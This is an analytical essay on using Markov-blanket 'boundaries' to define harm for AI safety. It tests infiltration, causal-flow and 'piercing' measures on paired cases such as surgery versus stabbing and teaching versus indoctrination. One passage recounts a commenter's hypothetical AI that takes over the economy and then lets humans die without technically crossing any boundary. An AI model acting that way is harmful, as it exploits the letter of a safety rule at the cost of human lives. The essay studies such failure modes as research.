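# Beneficial interventions that cross an agent's boundary: medicine, teaching, rescue and consent

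## The objection from surgery, teaching and rescue

In AI safety research, an agent's *boundary* is the part of it through which nearly all influence between its inside and the outside world passes. Since 2022 a small group of researchers has tried to use boundaries to define harm. In the simplest version, harming an agent means getting past its boundary. An observer could detect this by tracing causes and measuring information, without knowing what the agent wants or what is good for it. Engineers could then give an AI system a rule against harming people without first writing down human values. The standard objection is that surgeons, teachers and rescuers routinely change people from outside and often leave them much better off.

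### Boundaries and Markov blankets

The idea in its present form comes from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who set it out in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Critch uses "boundary" to mean an approximate causal separation between regions, in physical space or an abstract one such as a computer network. Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) reproduces Critch's examples, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a digital firewall and a national border. Arbitrary rules and social norms do not count, so someone who complains that a rude question "crossed my boundaries" is using the word in a different sense. Lakin prefers "membranes" partly to avoid this confusion.

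Critch divides the whole world, at each moment, into four parts that don't overlap. The *viscera* (V) are the inside of the living system. The *active boundary* (A) carries influence outward, as actions do, and the *passive boundary* (P) carries it inward, as perceptions do. Everything else is the *environment* (E). The parts need not be simple regions of space. In a person, the eyes and ears belong mostly to P, the moving hands and the voice to A, and the liver to V. From one moment to the next, the environment affects V and A only through P, and the viscera affect P and E only through A. Real organisms satisfy this approximately. Critch also requires the system to make decisions that maintain this four-part arrangement, as a cell does when it repairs its membrane.

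Statisticians call a separating layer of this kind a *Markov blanket*. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent. Suppose a night watchman can see a yard only on a camera screen, and the screen is right 80% of the time, whether or not a burglar is there. The watchman is alarmed with probability 90% when the screen shows a figure and 5% when it shows an empty yard. The chance that the watchman is alarmed is then 73% if there is a burglar (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05) and 22% if the yard is empty (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05). So the yard and the watchman's state of mind are correlated, but the correlation disappears for an observer who already knows what is on the screen. If the screen shows a figure, the chance of alarm is 90% whether or not a burglar is there. The screen is the passive boundary. If the watchman can affect the yard only by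 pressing a button that locks the gate, the button is the active boundary, and the screen and button together make up the blanket.

Suppose a colleague opens the door and shouts that there is a burglar outside. The watchman has now learned about the yard by a route other than the screen, so the separation has failed. Critch calls information that gets in this way *infiltration* and gives a formula for it. A burglar who came in through the same door would break the separation too.

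We therefore need to distinguish crossings from violations. A *crossing* is any influence, good or bad, that gets past a boundary. A *violation* is a crossing that wrongs the agent. Researchers in the field have not always used their terms consistently. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), a participant's reflections on a workshop about the mathematics of boundaries, describes conversations that kept turning into disguised negotiations over what the words meant. Whether surgery poses a difficulty can depend on whether a speaker means a crossing or a violation.

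### Why boundaries appealed to safety researchers

Critch holds that boundaries are more fundamental than preferences, and avoids saying that humans *prefer* to have their boundaries respected, since that would make the boundary one preference among many. Part of the reason is that outsiders can observe a boundary. Two observers who disagree about everything else can both count the bits of information that one variable carries about another, but they have to infer a preference from behaviour. Critch also speculates that parties with little in common will find it easier to agree on rules about boundaries than on rules about anyone's particular tastes. The same rule might also work for a bacterium, a person and a country.

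One reader objected that preferences are physical facts like any others, and that some can be observed directly, as when a program's goals are readable in its source code. The reader also granted that hidden preferences probably sit inside some boundary, and that the boundary will be easier to find than the preferences. That seems right, but it only concerns where the boundary lies. Knowing exactly where a patient's skin is doesn't tell an observer whether cutting through it will help the patient.

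David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, had a more specific use in mind. Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) outlines a plan in which people and AI tools build an explicit model of the world, and a formal checker then puts bounds on what an AI system would do in that model before anyone deploys the system. Dalrymple's *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* is that a limited set of prohibitions would be enough to check for. More exactly, it supposes that the possible histories in the model have some features, each scored at zero or below, that humans can understand. It also supposes that existential safety (roughly, humanity's survival) is very probable if every score stays near zero, and that existing science offers the means to keep the scores there. Dalrymple compares this to protecting people's hearing. A person who understands nothing about music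 can still be confident that a concert will not damage anyone's ears if the sound stays under 80 decibels.

Dalrymple was optimistic about the hypothesis largely because of the work on boundaries by Critch and by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. He thought it plausible that some natural property Q lies strictly between two moral extremes:

all principles that idealised human values would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

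This requires Q to be strong enough to rule out catastrophe but weak enough that any world that lives up to human values satisfies it. Nobody would then have to choose between following the rule and doing what is right.

By March 2024 Dalrymple regarded this draft as largely outdated by *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis for a research programme funded by the British government, but he had not given up on boundaries. In Lakin and Dalrymple's dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he says his ultimate goal is to formalize the injunctions against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy. The most ambitious part of that goal is an injunction against excluding humans from cooperation. He also agrees that protecting boundaries would not cover all of safety, and that things like clean air and clean water would need to be specified separately.

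### The objection

A commenter on Lakin's compilation accepted that researchers could formalise boundaries but denied that any simple rule of conduct would follow. The commenter wrote that people constantly intrude on the boundaries of other people, animals and organisations, and that a surgeon who intrudes on a patient's boundary is acting ethically. The commenter also described an AI system that lets everyone die without crossing anyone's boundary. The system automates the entire economy, waits until people have lost the ability to run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. A ban on crossing boundaries would therefore forbid some good acts and allow a terrible one.

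Lakin answered that treating a patient who has consented creates no conflict, though he added that consent does not always cancel a violation. He said the AI system that stops the machines commits a kind of theft if it had promised to support people. When the commenter gave the further example of killing Hitler in 1940, Lakin replied that the theory might need to minimise the total number of violations, but he disliked how close that comes to utilitarianism. These replies are reasonable for the particular examples, but they bring in consent, promises and a sum of violations across different people, none of which is in Critch's four-part diagram itself.

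In a separate exchange, a critic allowed that one could define the skin well enough to stop an AI system from stabbing someone with the actions immediately open to it. The system might still set up a long chain of devices that ended in a stabbing. To prevent this, its designers could penalise any breach of the person's boundary, however remote the cause. But the critic pointed out that the system might then interfere when the person goes to get vaccinated or to have plastic surgery. More thorough protection would give the system reason to prevent more of these visits. Plastic surgery is the harder example for a theory that does without preferences, because a vaccine wards off a disease that someone might describe in biological terms, while the good of a reshaped nose depends almost entirely on the patient's wanting it.

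The most striking version of the objection appears in a sympathetic 2023 account of Dalrymple's plan by Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin, which the compilation quotes. They report that the plan would keep people from dying of violence or pandemics but probably not of cancer. Cancer takes place inside the Markov blanket, so treating it would conflict with preserving the boundary. A guardian of boundaries can try to stop a virus before it enters the body, for example by filtering the air, though a vaccine would itself cross the boundary. A tumour grows from the patient's own cells, so only the scalpel and drugs used to treat it cross the boundary.

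How much this objection matters depends on what the boundary is for. Dalrymple wanted a stopgap that would hold off catastrophe while people worked on the harder problem of values, and that could leave cancer treatment to existing hospitals. For an initial period, his plan scores only the effects of the AI system's own actions, so a human surgeon's incisions would presumably not count against the system. But a bare ban on crossings fails as a definition of harm by Dalrymple's own standard. Idealised human values would surely endorse removing tumours. A world that lived up to those values would contain many crossings, some very likely carried out by AI systems, so "no crossings" cannot be the property Q. Dalrymple appears to accept this, since his dialogue with Lakin gives a surgeon's blade as an example of something patients must be able to let through.

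### Four pairs of cases

A fair test of any replacement must compare acts that affect the boundary in much the same way but differ in whether they help. Four pairs are enough, and each tests a different point.

*Surgery and stabbing.* A surgeon removing a tumour and an attacker may both cut open a person's abdomen with the same blade. Almost anywhere outside an operating theatre, deliberately cutting someone would bring a criminal charge. The surgeon usually escapes one because they aim to cure the patient and have the patient's permission, but neither fact is visible in the cut. A criterion might still separate the two acts by their aftermath alone, since a stabbing victim may bleed to death. This is harder when an organ thief removes a healthy kidney under anaesthetic, closes the wound neatly and sends the victim home, because the thief has done almost exactly what a transplant surgeon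 does to a willing donor.

*Teaching and indoctrination.* A teacher and a cult recruiter may each talk to the same student for a hundred hours. Both influence the student through the eyes and ears, the expected channels, so a criterion based on leaks past the passive boundary may not flag either one. The risk is that it permits indoctrination, whereas in the earlier case the risk was that it condemned surgery. Both speakers may also change what the student believes and wants. Asking the student afterwards which of them did good may not settle the question, because a successful recruit will be grateful.

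A lifeguard drags an unconscious swimmer out of the sea, and a kidnapper drags a drugged victim into a van. Both move a person who has not agreed to it and cannot make a decision at the time. Critics who answer the surgery case by pointing to the patient's signed consent cannot give the same answer for the rescue.

*Food and poison.* People swallow both, often willingly. A commenter on Lakin and Dalrymple's dialogue asked which toxins, and how much of them, one may feed somebody before it becomes a boundary violation. The examples were the carbon dioxide in one's breath, a little alcohol and a lot of alcohol. The commenter could not think of a single rule that would be compelling everywhere. A peanut that is harmless to one guest can kill another, so the difference between food and poison cannot lie in the substance alone, or in the route it takes.

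The question is whether a criterion that uses only flows of information and relations of cause and effect can separate the helpful member of each pair from the harmful one. Such a criterion can use how much entered the agent and by what route, how the outcome differs from what would otherwise have happened, and what happens to the agent for years afterwards. It cannot use the agent's wants, whether actual or idealised, or treat anyone's permission as settling the matter. It also cannot use words like "injury", "health" and "cure" unless somebody can define them by flows and causes, because their everyday meanings already include a judgement about what is good for the patient. The surgeon's benevolent aim is excluded for the same reason, since it is an aim to cure. When a patient says yes, that is a physical event at the active boundary, and the criterion could register it as a sound but not,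 without some addition, as permission for this operation and no other.

If flows and causes cannot sort the pairs, the remaining question is how little we can add to do so. One fact about what the patient said might be enough, or we might need a *full value specification*, a statement of what is good for people that is complete enough to rank all the outcomes an intervention might produce. If we need the full specification, appealing to boundaries saves no work.

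The tests depend on a prior value judgement about whose boundaries count. Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024) begins its examples with a bacterium, whose membrane shields its internal processes from outside influence. Penicillin kills bacteria by destroying the wall around that membrane, so under a criterion that gave every boundary equal weight, a course of penicillin would count as mass killing. When Lakin asked, Dalrymple agreed that he means the boundaries of beings that matter morally, humans above all and to some degree animals and plants. Someone has to decide which beings those are, because measuring information cannot settle it. But a list of whom to protect is much less than an account of what is good for them, and the four pairs all concern people, whom any such list would include.

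## What a measure of infiltration registers

Critch's infiltration is the obvious criterion to try first, because it is defined entirely in terms of probabilities. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) proposes using it unchanged, defining a boundary violation as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket. Critch claimed only that infiltration is an inward crossing, and he allowed that some crossings do no violence to the agent. Only Lakin's version, then, has to distinguish the surgeon from the attacker.

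### The formula

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch models the world as a chain of complete states, one per time step, in which the future depends on the past only through the present. Let V, A, P and E stand for the viscera, active boundary, passive boundary and environment at one step, and let a prime mark the next step. The infiltration at that step is

I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

The letter I stands for *mutual information*, which is easiest to define using entropy. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a quantity in bits, and equals −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the quantity's possible values, where p is the probability of each value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads one time in ten has 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. The mutual information between two quantities is how much learning one reduces the entropy of the other, on average. The observer already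 knows everything to the right of the vertical bar.

Suppose an observer knows an agent's inner state (V), its current actions (A) and everything it perceives (P). Infiltration is the number of extra bits this observer would gain about the agent's next inner state and next action by learning the state of the rest of the world. Because the observer knows V, the measure excludes changes that would have happened inside the agent anyway, such as a tumour growing at its usual rate. Knowing A excludes the effects of what the agent is doing, such as a runner getting out of breath, and knowing P excludes everything that arrives through the senses. If infiltration is zero, a full description of the universe would not improve the observer's predictions of the agent. Critch cares about the quantity because a system can be exactly described as making its own decisions only if nothing outside affects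 it except through its perceptions.

Critch combines the steps with an aggregation function, which could be an average, a discounted average or a maximum, and he leaves the choice open. The choice can greatly change how two interventions compare. Suppose a comatose patient is on a drip, the dose depends on which of two nurses is on duty, and the difference shows up in the patient's blood. If each nurse is equally likely and a step lasts a day, the drip scores 1 bit every day. Now suppose an attacker tosses a coin on one day of the year and stabs a sleeping man if it lands heads. An average over the year gives the drip 1 bit and the stabbing about 0.003, while a maximum gives both 1 bit.

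*Exfiltration*, the counterpart of infiltration, is the information that escapes from the viscera without passing through the agent's actions. It is defined as I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E). Lakin connects it with privacy and mind-reading. A chest X-ray is an everyday medical example.

### A one-bit patient

Critch gives no medical example, so the following minimal one is made up. A patient has two possible inner states, well and ill. The patient is unconscious, so A and P stay the same throughout and can be left out of the calculation. The environment contains a fair coin.

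In the first story the patient is ill. If the coin lands heads, a surgeon operates and the patient is well at the next step. If it lands tails, nobody operates and the patient stays ill. An observer who knows only the patient's present state has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one. Learning how the coin fell removes all of that uncertainty, so the infiltration is 1 bit.

In the second story, the patient starts out well. If the coin lands heads, an attacker comes and makes the patient ill, and if it lands tails, nobody comes. The observer again starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and loses all of it on seeing the coin, so the infiltration is 1 bit.

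If the coin lands heads one time in ten, both stories score 0.469 bits. If the coin has two heads, both score 0, because the observer can already predict the next state and learns nothing from the environment. The measure therefore doesn't register a stabbing that was certain to happen.

The surgeon's story and the attacker's would tie whatever numbers we used for both, because mutual information depends only on how probable the combinations of states are. Renaming the states does not change it, as long as different states keep different names. Swapping "well" and "ill" throughout turns the surgeon's story into the attacker's, but each event keeps its probability under its new name, so every term in the sum stays the same. Any other measure that ignores names in this way must also give the two stories the same score. Adding a measure of distance between states would not help, since the distance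 from ill to well is the same as the distance from well to ill.

Real operations and real stabbings will usually have different infiltration scores, but the difference depends on the variety of possible outcomes and has little to do with harm. Suppose a surgeon fits whichever of eight slightly different hip implants the hospital has in stock, each equally likely. The implant leaves 3 bits of information about the stockroom inside the patient. A poisoner who tosses a coin to decide whether to kill or spare a sleeping victim leaves 1 bit. A system built to keep infiltration low would penalize the hip replacement three times as heavily as the poisoner's act.

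Both stories also assume that the blade reaches the patient's insides by some route other than the passive boundary, and whether it does depends on modelling choices. A punch that ruptures the spleen passes all of its force through the skin. If the skin belongs to P and each time step lasts a microsecond, an observer who knows the exact state of the skin can predict what will happen to the spleen next, so the punch scores roughly zero. With one-second steps, the fist and the ruptured spleen fall in consecutive steps, and the punch scores above zero. Critch mentions that one could add a parameter for the length of a time step but doesn't think it crucial. He may be right when it comes to defining a boundary, but the parameter seems crucial for deciding whether a punch counts as a violation.

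Sorting body parts raises a similar difficulty. Critch classes boundary features as passive if the environment mainly controls them, and in discussion he suggested computing how much control the inside and the outside have over each feature. During an operation, the surgeon controls much of the patient's body. If an observer repeated the sorting then, parts of the open abdomen might move from the viscera to the passive boundary, and the surgeon's work on them would no longer count as infiltration. The same would apply to an attacker's actions on a victim the attacker had drugged.

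### Perception and omission

Teaching and indoctrination both score zero because both come in through the passive boundary. Suppose a coin flip determines whether a voice shouts "fire", and a woman runs if she hears it. The coin and the running share 1 bit of information. But the observer in Critch's formula already knows what she has heard, and so learns nothing more from the coin. The score is zero whether or not there is a fire, and the same is true of a lesson, lie or threat that reaches the listener entirely through the ears.

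This fits poorly with Lakin's aims, since he gave mind control as an example of violating a person's informational boundary. A commenter on his post observed that knowing an attacker can only get in through the expected channels isn't much comfort. The commenter's remedy against a sufficiently clever environment was to stop taking input altogether, possibly for a very long time. Lakin agreed with the point about channels and hoped that a later proposal would deal with it. A measure that leaves out perception also can't distinguish teaching from manipulation.

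Leaving out perception also has the strange effect that seeing an attack coming can lower its infiltration score. If the sleeping victim wakes and sees the knife, an observer who knows what the victim sees can predict the wound, and learning the knife's position adds nothing. The infiltration falls from 1 bit to 0, although the blow is the same and most people would think the victim's situation had got worse. For the same reason, a general anaesthetic can raise an operation's infiltration score, because the patient gets no warning of the scalpel.

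The infiltration scores of food and poison depend on whether the mouth and the lining of the gut count as part of the passive boundary. If they do, an observer who knows their full state can predict what the bloodstream will absorb, so a meal and a poisoning can both score zero. If they don't, both score above zero. Nothing in the formula justifies drawing the boundary differently for food than for poison.

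Suppose a swimmer lies unconscious in still water and will certainly drown without help. A bystander who is sure to walk away has no effect on the swimmer and scores 0 for infiltration. A lifeguard who is sure to pull the swimmer out also scores 0, because the outcome is just as predictable. The score rises above 0 only when it is uncertain whether the person will help. If a fair coin decides, the swimmer's fate carries 1 bit of information about the coin. A machine told to minimise infiltration could therefore satisfy the instruction equally well by always rescuing drowning people or by always walking away.

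### Measuring causes by intervention

The problems with the certain stabbing and the visible knife both seem to come from the familiar mistake of measuring correlation when the question is about causes. A knife that always strikes has no variation for anything to correlate with, but it still causes the wound. Other researchers met this problem long before anyone in AI safety did, and several proposed measures that rely on *interventions*. One imagines setting a variable to a chosen value, rather than just observing it, and seeing what changes downstream.

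*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example of the difference. Two devices each hold a 0 or a 1 and start in opposite states. In the first version, each device copies the other at every step, so both flip back and forth. In the second, each device ignores the other and inverts its own state. The two versions look identical from outside. A measure like infiltration gives zero for both, because each device's past is enough to predict its future. Ay and Polani's measure, *information flow*, gives 1 bit for the copying devices and 0 for the inverting ones, because changing one of the copying devices by hand would change its partner.

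Correlational and causal measures can differ widely even in systems not designed to show the difference. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared the two on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each update according to their own state and their two neighbours'. Over most of the row, the cells repeated a cycle of up to four steps, too long for a two-state cell to produce without its neighbours. In these regions the correlational measure, *transfer entropy*, was close to zero, while the causal measure, *information flow*, was high. On average, a cell's influence on its right-hand neighbour was 0.080 or 0.193 bits by two versions of transfer entropy and 0.523 bits by information flow. Lizier and Prokopenko regard both results as correct answers to different questions. Infiltration is closely related to transfer entropy, so a ventilator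 that keeps a patient breathing at a perfectly steady rhythm and a steady drip of poison would probably both score almost zero.

Ay and Polani's measure, information flow, also handles the visible knife. In one of their examples, which has the same structure, a single source sends copies of its state to two places, and the outcome depends on only the first copy. In the knife case, the source is the attacker's decision, the first copy is the movement of the knife, and the second is what the victim sees. An observer who already knows what the victim sees learns nothing more about the wound from the knife's movement. The information flow is still 1 bit, because moving the knife differently while holding the victim's view fixed would change the wound.

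Not every interventional measure registers a stabbing that is certain to happen. Ay and Polani's measure of information flow weights each setting of the cause by how often it naturally occurs. If the knife always strikes, the possibility that it doesn't gets no weight, so the flow is zero.

The same holds for the measure that Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues propose in *Quantifying causal influences* (2012). They use diagrams in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. To measure an arrow's strength, they imagine cutting it and feeding the effect random input, drawn from the same distribution as the real signal but independent of everything else. The arrow's strength is the difference this makes to the whole system, in bits. In their vaccine example, older people ask for the vaccine more often and it protects them less. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection amounts to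 handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or demand. But Janzing and colleagues require that the arrow's strength equal the mutual information between X and Y when X is the only cause of Y and nothing else connects them. If a blow never varies, the random input is the same blow every time, so cutting the arrow changes nothing and its measured strength is zero.

Janzing and colleagues' measure detects an effect that both infiltration and Ay and Polani's information flow miss. In another invented case, a drug cures ill people and makes healthy people ill, as a very toxic medicine might. Half the people in a ward are ill. A doctor injects exactly those who are ill, in their sleep, and the whole ward ends up well. A poisoner with the same drug injects exactly those who are well, and the whole ward ends up ill. In both cases a patient's initial state determines whether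 they are injected, so an observer who knows that state learns nothing from seeing the injection, and infiltration is zero. Information flow is also zero, because once the patient's state is fixed, whether they are injected cannot vary. Janzing and colleagues analyse this same structure, as a logic gate whose two inputs always agree, and object to the result of zero. Their own measure gives 1 bit for both the doctor and the poisoner, since random injections would leave each patient with an even chance of ending up well.

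A measure can register a blow that is certain to happen only if it counts what the cause could do as well as what it usually does. Janzing and colleagues discuss two such measures, though they recommend a different one. *Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information one can get by choosing how often the cause takes each value, and they describe it as measuring potential influence. The *average causal effect* is the change in the probability of an outcome when one switches the cause on by hand. The scores below are for the invented cases, where "acting" means operating, stabbing or injecting.

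| How the act comes about | Infiltration | Information flow (Ay and Polani) | Arrow strength (Janzing and colleagues) | Channel capacity | Average causal effect on being well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin decides, patient unconscious | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 for the surgeon, −1 for the attacker |
| A fair coin decides, patient sees it coming | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 for the surgeon, −1 for the attacker |
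| The act is certain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 for the surgeon, −1 for the attacker |
| The patient's state decides who gets the drug | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 for both doctor and poisoner |

The first four measures give the helpful and the harmful act the same number in every row. They all ignore names, so the relabelling argument applies to them as it did to infiltration. Better causal measurement can correct the results for the certain blow and the visible knife, but it still gives cure and injury the same number.

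Only the average causal effect has a sign, and that sign depends on the choice to count "well" as the outcome of interest. If "ill" were counted instead, the surgeon would get −1 and the attacker +1. Clinical trials routinely use this sort of measure without objection because the researchers say at the start that they hope for recovery. With two states, the value judgement is about as small as it can be. An operation in which a patient loses a leg and gains ten years of life needs a larger one. The last row shows a further limit. Given at random across the ward, the drug does as much good as harm, so the average causal effect is zero even for a doctor who cures everybody.

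The formula for infiltration can also misattribute influence. Suppose a nurse gives the two-sided drug to people at random. Knowing only who got it, or only who was ill beforehand, doesn't help predict who will end up well, but knowing both is enough to predict it with certainty. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, use an example with this structure to argue that conditioning on a variable does not subtract its influence. It removes the information that the two causes share but adds whatever they produce only in combination. Here the 1 bit belongs to the drug and the patient jointly, but the formula attributes all of it to the environment. The same problem arises when a peanut kills an allergic guest. James and colleagues conjecture that Ay and Polani's measure also has this fault.

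*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that arrow strength isn't meant to divide up responsibility either. A theory of who harmed whom will need some way to divide joint effects. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) offers another revision of conditional mutual information, because the standard version need not reflect the causal nature of a flow. None of this work tries to distinguish good effects from bad ones, which is reasonable for research on networks and automata.

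### Which histories count

Every score so far depends on a probability, and it is not obvious where that probability should come from. In Critch's full definition, infiltration is a function of a distribution over entire histories of the world. A contributor to LessWrong planned to implement the definition with neural networks that would search for the division of the world that minimised infiltration and exfiltration, but dropped the plan on realising how much depended on this distribution.

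The argument uses Lenia, a smooth relative of the Game of Life in which some patterns, known as gliders, hold together as they move. If every history in the distribution contains one glider crossing empty space, so little happens that many ways of dividing up the world will show low infiltration, and most of these "boundaries" are accidental. If the histories also include obstacles and projectiles that the glider survives, the accidental boundaries no longer show low infiltration and the glider's own boundary stands out. The second distribution seems much better, but that judgement comes from outside the formula, because someone has to decide which dangers are realistic enough to include. The contributor allowed that our physical world may have a single correct distribution that all observers could agree on, which would remove the ambiguity. The ambiguity remains for a simulation or for an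 engineer with limited data.

Suppose surgeons operate on one in ten of the patients in a ward on a given day, and attackers stab one in ten thousand of the people asleep in a city on a given night. In the simple two-state model, the ward scores 0.469 bits per patient and the city about 0.0015 bits per sleeper, so the ward has over 300 times as much infiltration per person by this measure. If the observer looks only at patients already on the operating table, where surgery is practically certain, the score drops to almost nothing, even though the same thing happens to each patient's body.

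An observer could score single events instead of averages, as Lizier and Prokopenko do for single cells at single moments. The score is then the logarithm of the factor by which knowing the source's state raises the event's probability. A stabbing that had a chance of one in ten thousand would score about 13.3 bits if knowing the source's state made it certain. An equally unlikely life-saving operation would get the same score. A stabbing would also score less in a city where stabbings were common, so a rule that used this score would give the least protection to people in dangerous places.

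The contributor concluded that boundaries should rest on causes. The distribution should come from stable mechanisms in the world, such as a gun that fires bullets in random directions, and the observer should test the system by intervening on those mechanisms. The contributor suggested *Discovering agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) as a model. *Discovering agents* presents the first causal discovery algorithm for finding agents in empirical data. Roughly, one changes how the world responds to a system's behaviour and checks whether the system adapts. A rock that happens to block a pipe won't adapt if the pipe gets wider, but a plumber will.

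This reduces the arbitrariness and gives a better reason for calling something an agent. But it doesn't answer the relabelling argument, because a complete causal model of the operating theatre and one of the stabbing can still be identical except for their labels.

### Finding the agents first

All of this assumes that the observer knows which variables belong to the patient. In December 2025 Gunnar Zarncke, who runs a German nonprofit for AI alignment research, published *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, an attempt to avoid that assumption. The method is meant to find agents in raw data without a prior description of them. The Foresight Institute's page *Gunnar Zarncke* (2026) lists it as a continuing project, which might one day let regulators detect agents without relying on the designers' description of a system.

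Zarncke generated the data with a simulation in which simple controllers shared a simplified environment. His program first discards variables that hardly change. It groups the rest into clusters of variables that carry a lot of information about each other, then tests whether each cluster has a Markov blanket. No real boundary passes this test perfectly, so the program tolerates a small amount of leftover mutual information, ε. If the clusters fail, it tries again with fewer, larger ones. Finally, it labels the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal, and treats everything else as external.

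In Zarncke's results, agents quickly merged into one if they shared resources or otherwise interacted. He thought this made sense, since the agents weren't independent and he had set ε as low as was practical. Agents that did exactly the same thing also merged, even when they had no contact. His example is solar panels in different places that all respond to the same sun.

A surgeon and a patient are closely coupled. The surgeon's next movement depends on where the patient is bleeding, and the patient's blood pressure depends on the surgeon's last movement. If the finding carries over, a strict version of the program would draw one boundary around both of them. The incision would then be an event inside a single larger agent, and no infiltration would occur. But the same reasoning would merge a victim with a torturer who watches the victim's reactions and adjusts to them, so it would not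 distinguish surgery from torture.

This extrapolation calls for caution. The experiment used toy controllers, and Zarncke notes that the number of combinations to check grows very fast and that nobody can record a person's inner variables in the way the method requires. He also found that variables that seldom change tend to be mislabeled unless there is a great deal of data, and he altered his controllers to avoid rare changes. Most people have major surgery only a few times in their lives, so such a program would handle it badly.

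For surgeon and patient to still count as separate agents during the operation, ε must be loosened until it is at least as large as the information that passes between them outside the normal channels. But an observer who uses the same ε to identify violations will then count neither the operation nor any assault that leaks no more information than the operation does.

The more promising approach is to map the patient's boundary before surgery, using data from an ordinary week, and keep the map fixed during the operation. This prevents the merging and stops anyone from reclassifying an open abdomen as a sensory organ. The incision would again count as infiltration, but so would a stabbing, and both would measure 1 bit in the two-state model.

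## Departure from normal working

A stabbed man and a cured patient can each carry one bit from outside, but only the patient's body returns to working normally. This suggests comparing an agent with some standard of normal working instead of counting the bits that crossed its boundary. Dalrymple's version uses a model of how a typical person perceives, moves and decides. Christopher Boorse, an American philosopher of medicine, had built a more detailed standard from physiology decades earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI.

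### Piercing

Dalrymple defined *piercing* in the discussion of Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. The definition compares how well two rough models, both using Critch's four parts, predict the same person. In the bounded model, the outside can affect the inside only through the passive boundary. The open model is the best model that can be built from the same variables when influences may also pass directly between the outside and the inside.

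A third, much more detailed model of the physical world supplies the events to predict. An observer runs it once with the act and once without, and measures the errors of the two rough models each time. The act pierces the boundary if it makes the bounded model do worse relative to the open one. If B and O stand for the errors of the bounded and open models, the act pierces when

[B(act) − O(act)] − [B(no act) − O(no act)] > 0

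Subtracting O removes errors unrelated to the boundary, such as those caused by a seizure neither model could foresee, while faults the bounded model already had are removed by subtracting the history without the act.

Dalrymple doesn't specify a measure of error. One common measure is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose the bounded model gives a probability of one in a thousand that a sleeping man will have a deep wound by morning. If an attacker stabs him, that model's error is about 10 bits. The open model can take the approaching knife into account, so its error is close to zero. Without the attack, both errors are close to zero. The stabbing therefore scores about 10 bits, even if it was certain to happen. This is an improvement on infiltration, which gave a score of zero when the stabbing was certain.

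The improvement depends on fixing the bounded model in advance, which Dalrymple seems to intend when he refers to typical humans. If the observer refitted both models to a world where this stabbing was certain, the bounded model would predict the wound perfectly and the score would fall back to zero.

### Seven questions and answers

A commenter put seven numbered questions to Dalrymple about what counts as piercing, and he answered them in order.

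| | Act | Does it pierce? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speaking, which distracts someone | Probably not | Ordinary speech follows the usual flow of information through the senses |
| 2 | Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | A safety plan must require food, clean water and a livable atmosphere separately |
| 3 | Keeping a cure from someone who is dying | Definitely not | Failing to help has no counterfactual impact |
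| 4 | Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets |
| 5 | Giving someone food they would have bought anyway | Probably not | The food is within operating conditions, provided the person has the usual control over accepting it |
| 6 | Offering a bad trade that someone will accept because of an advert they just saw | Definitely not | The person offering the trade did not corrupt the tendency they exploit |
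| 7 | Showing the advert | Maybe | It depends on whether the advert works in the way people typically influence each other |

*Operating conditions* are the range of boundary states within which the bounded model is supposed to hold. Dalrymple sees no fundamental difference between sound and touch. In his view, a sound pierces the boundary if it takes the boundary's state outside this range or causes damage, meaning inner changes that are not well modelled as mental states. He says an advert of unprecedented power would also pierce the boundary, but concedes that familiar adverts are already bad and that psychological harm needs its own criteria.

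Another commenter asked whether the third answer still holds when the disease is about to cross the patient's boundary and the cure would stop it. Under the definition it does, because keeping the cure in a drawer is itself the history without the act. There is nothing to compare it with, so the score is zero.

The second and fourth answers are harder to reconcile. Neither the person who destroys the food nor the one who pours the concrete touches anyone. The concrete pierces the boundary because typical people can walk to the next street, and now this person can't. But typical people can also walk to a shop for a meal, and destroying all the food takes away that ability too. Whether starving someone counts as piercing the boundary therefore depends on which ordinary abilities the modeller thought to include. Dalrymple adds that pouring more concrete around someone who is already effectively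 imprisoned causes no additional error.

### Surgery, sleep and a new cure

If the bounded model also assigns a tumour a one-in-a-thousand chance of disappearing overnight, a surgeon who removes it scores about 10 bits, the same as the attacker. Arguably, a good model of a typical person should cover operations, since they are a familiar part of human life. The modeller could treat a blade against the skin as one more state of the passive boundary and record what usually follows. This would lower the surgeon's score, but also the attacker's, because a model that can predict how flesh responds to a scalpel can also predict a knife wound.

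General anaesthesia raises the same difficulty. An injected drug reaches the brain without passing through the senses, and the patient stops answering questions. A model of a waking person then fails badly. People also stop answering questions when they fall asleep every night, so any usable model needs a separate account of sleep. Adding an account of anaesthesia would make surgical patients predictable again, but it would also make someone predictable after a stranger had spiked their drink with a similar drug. Without that account, routine anaesthesia would count as piercing the patient's boundary.

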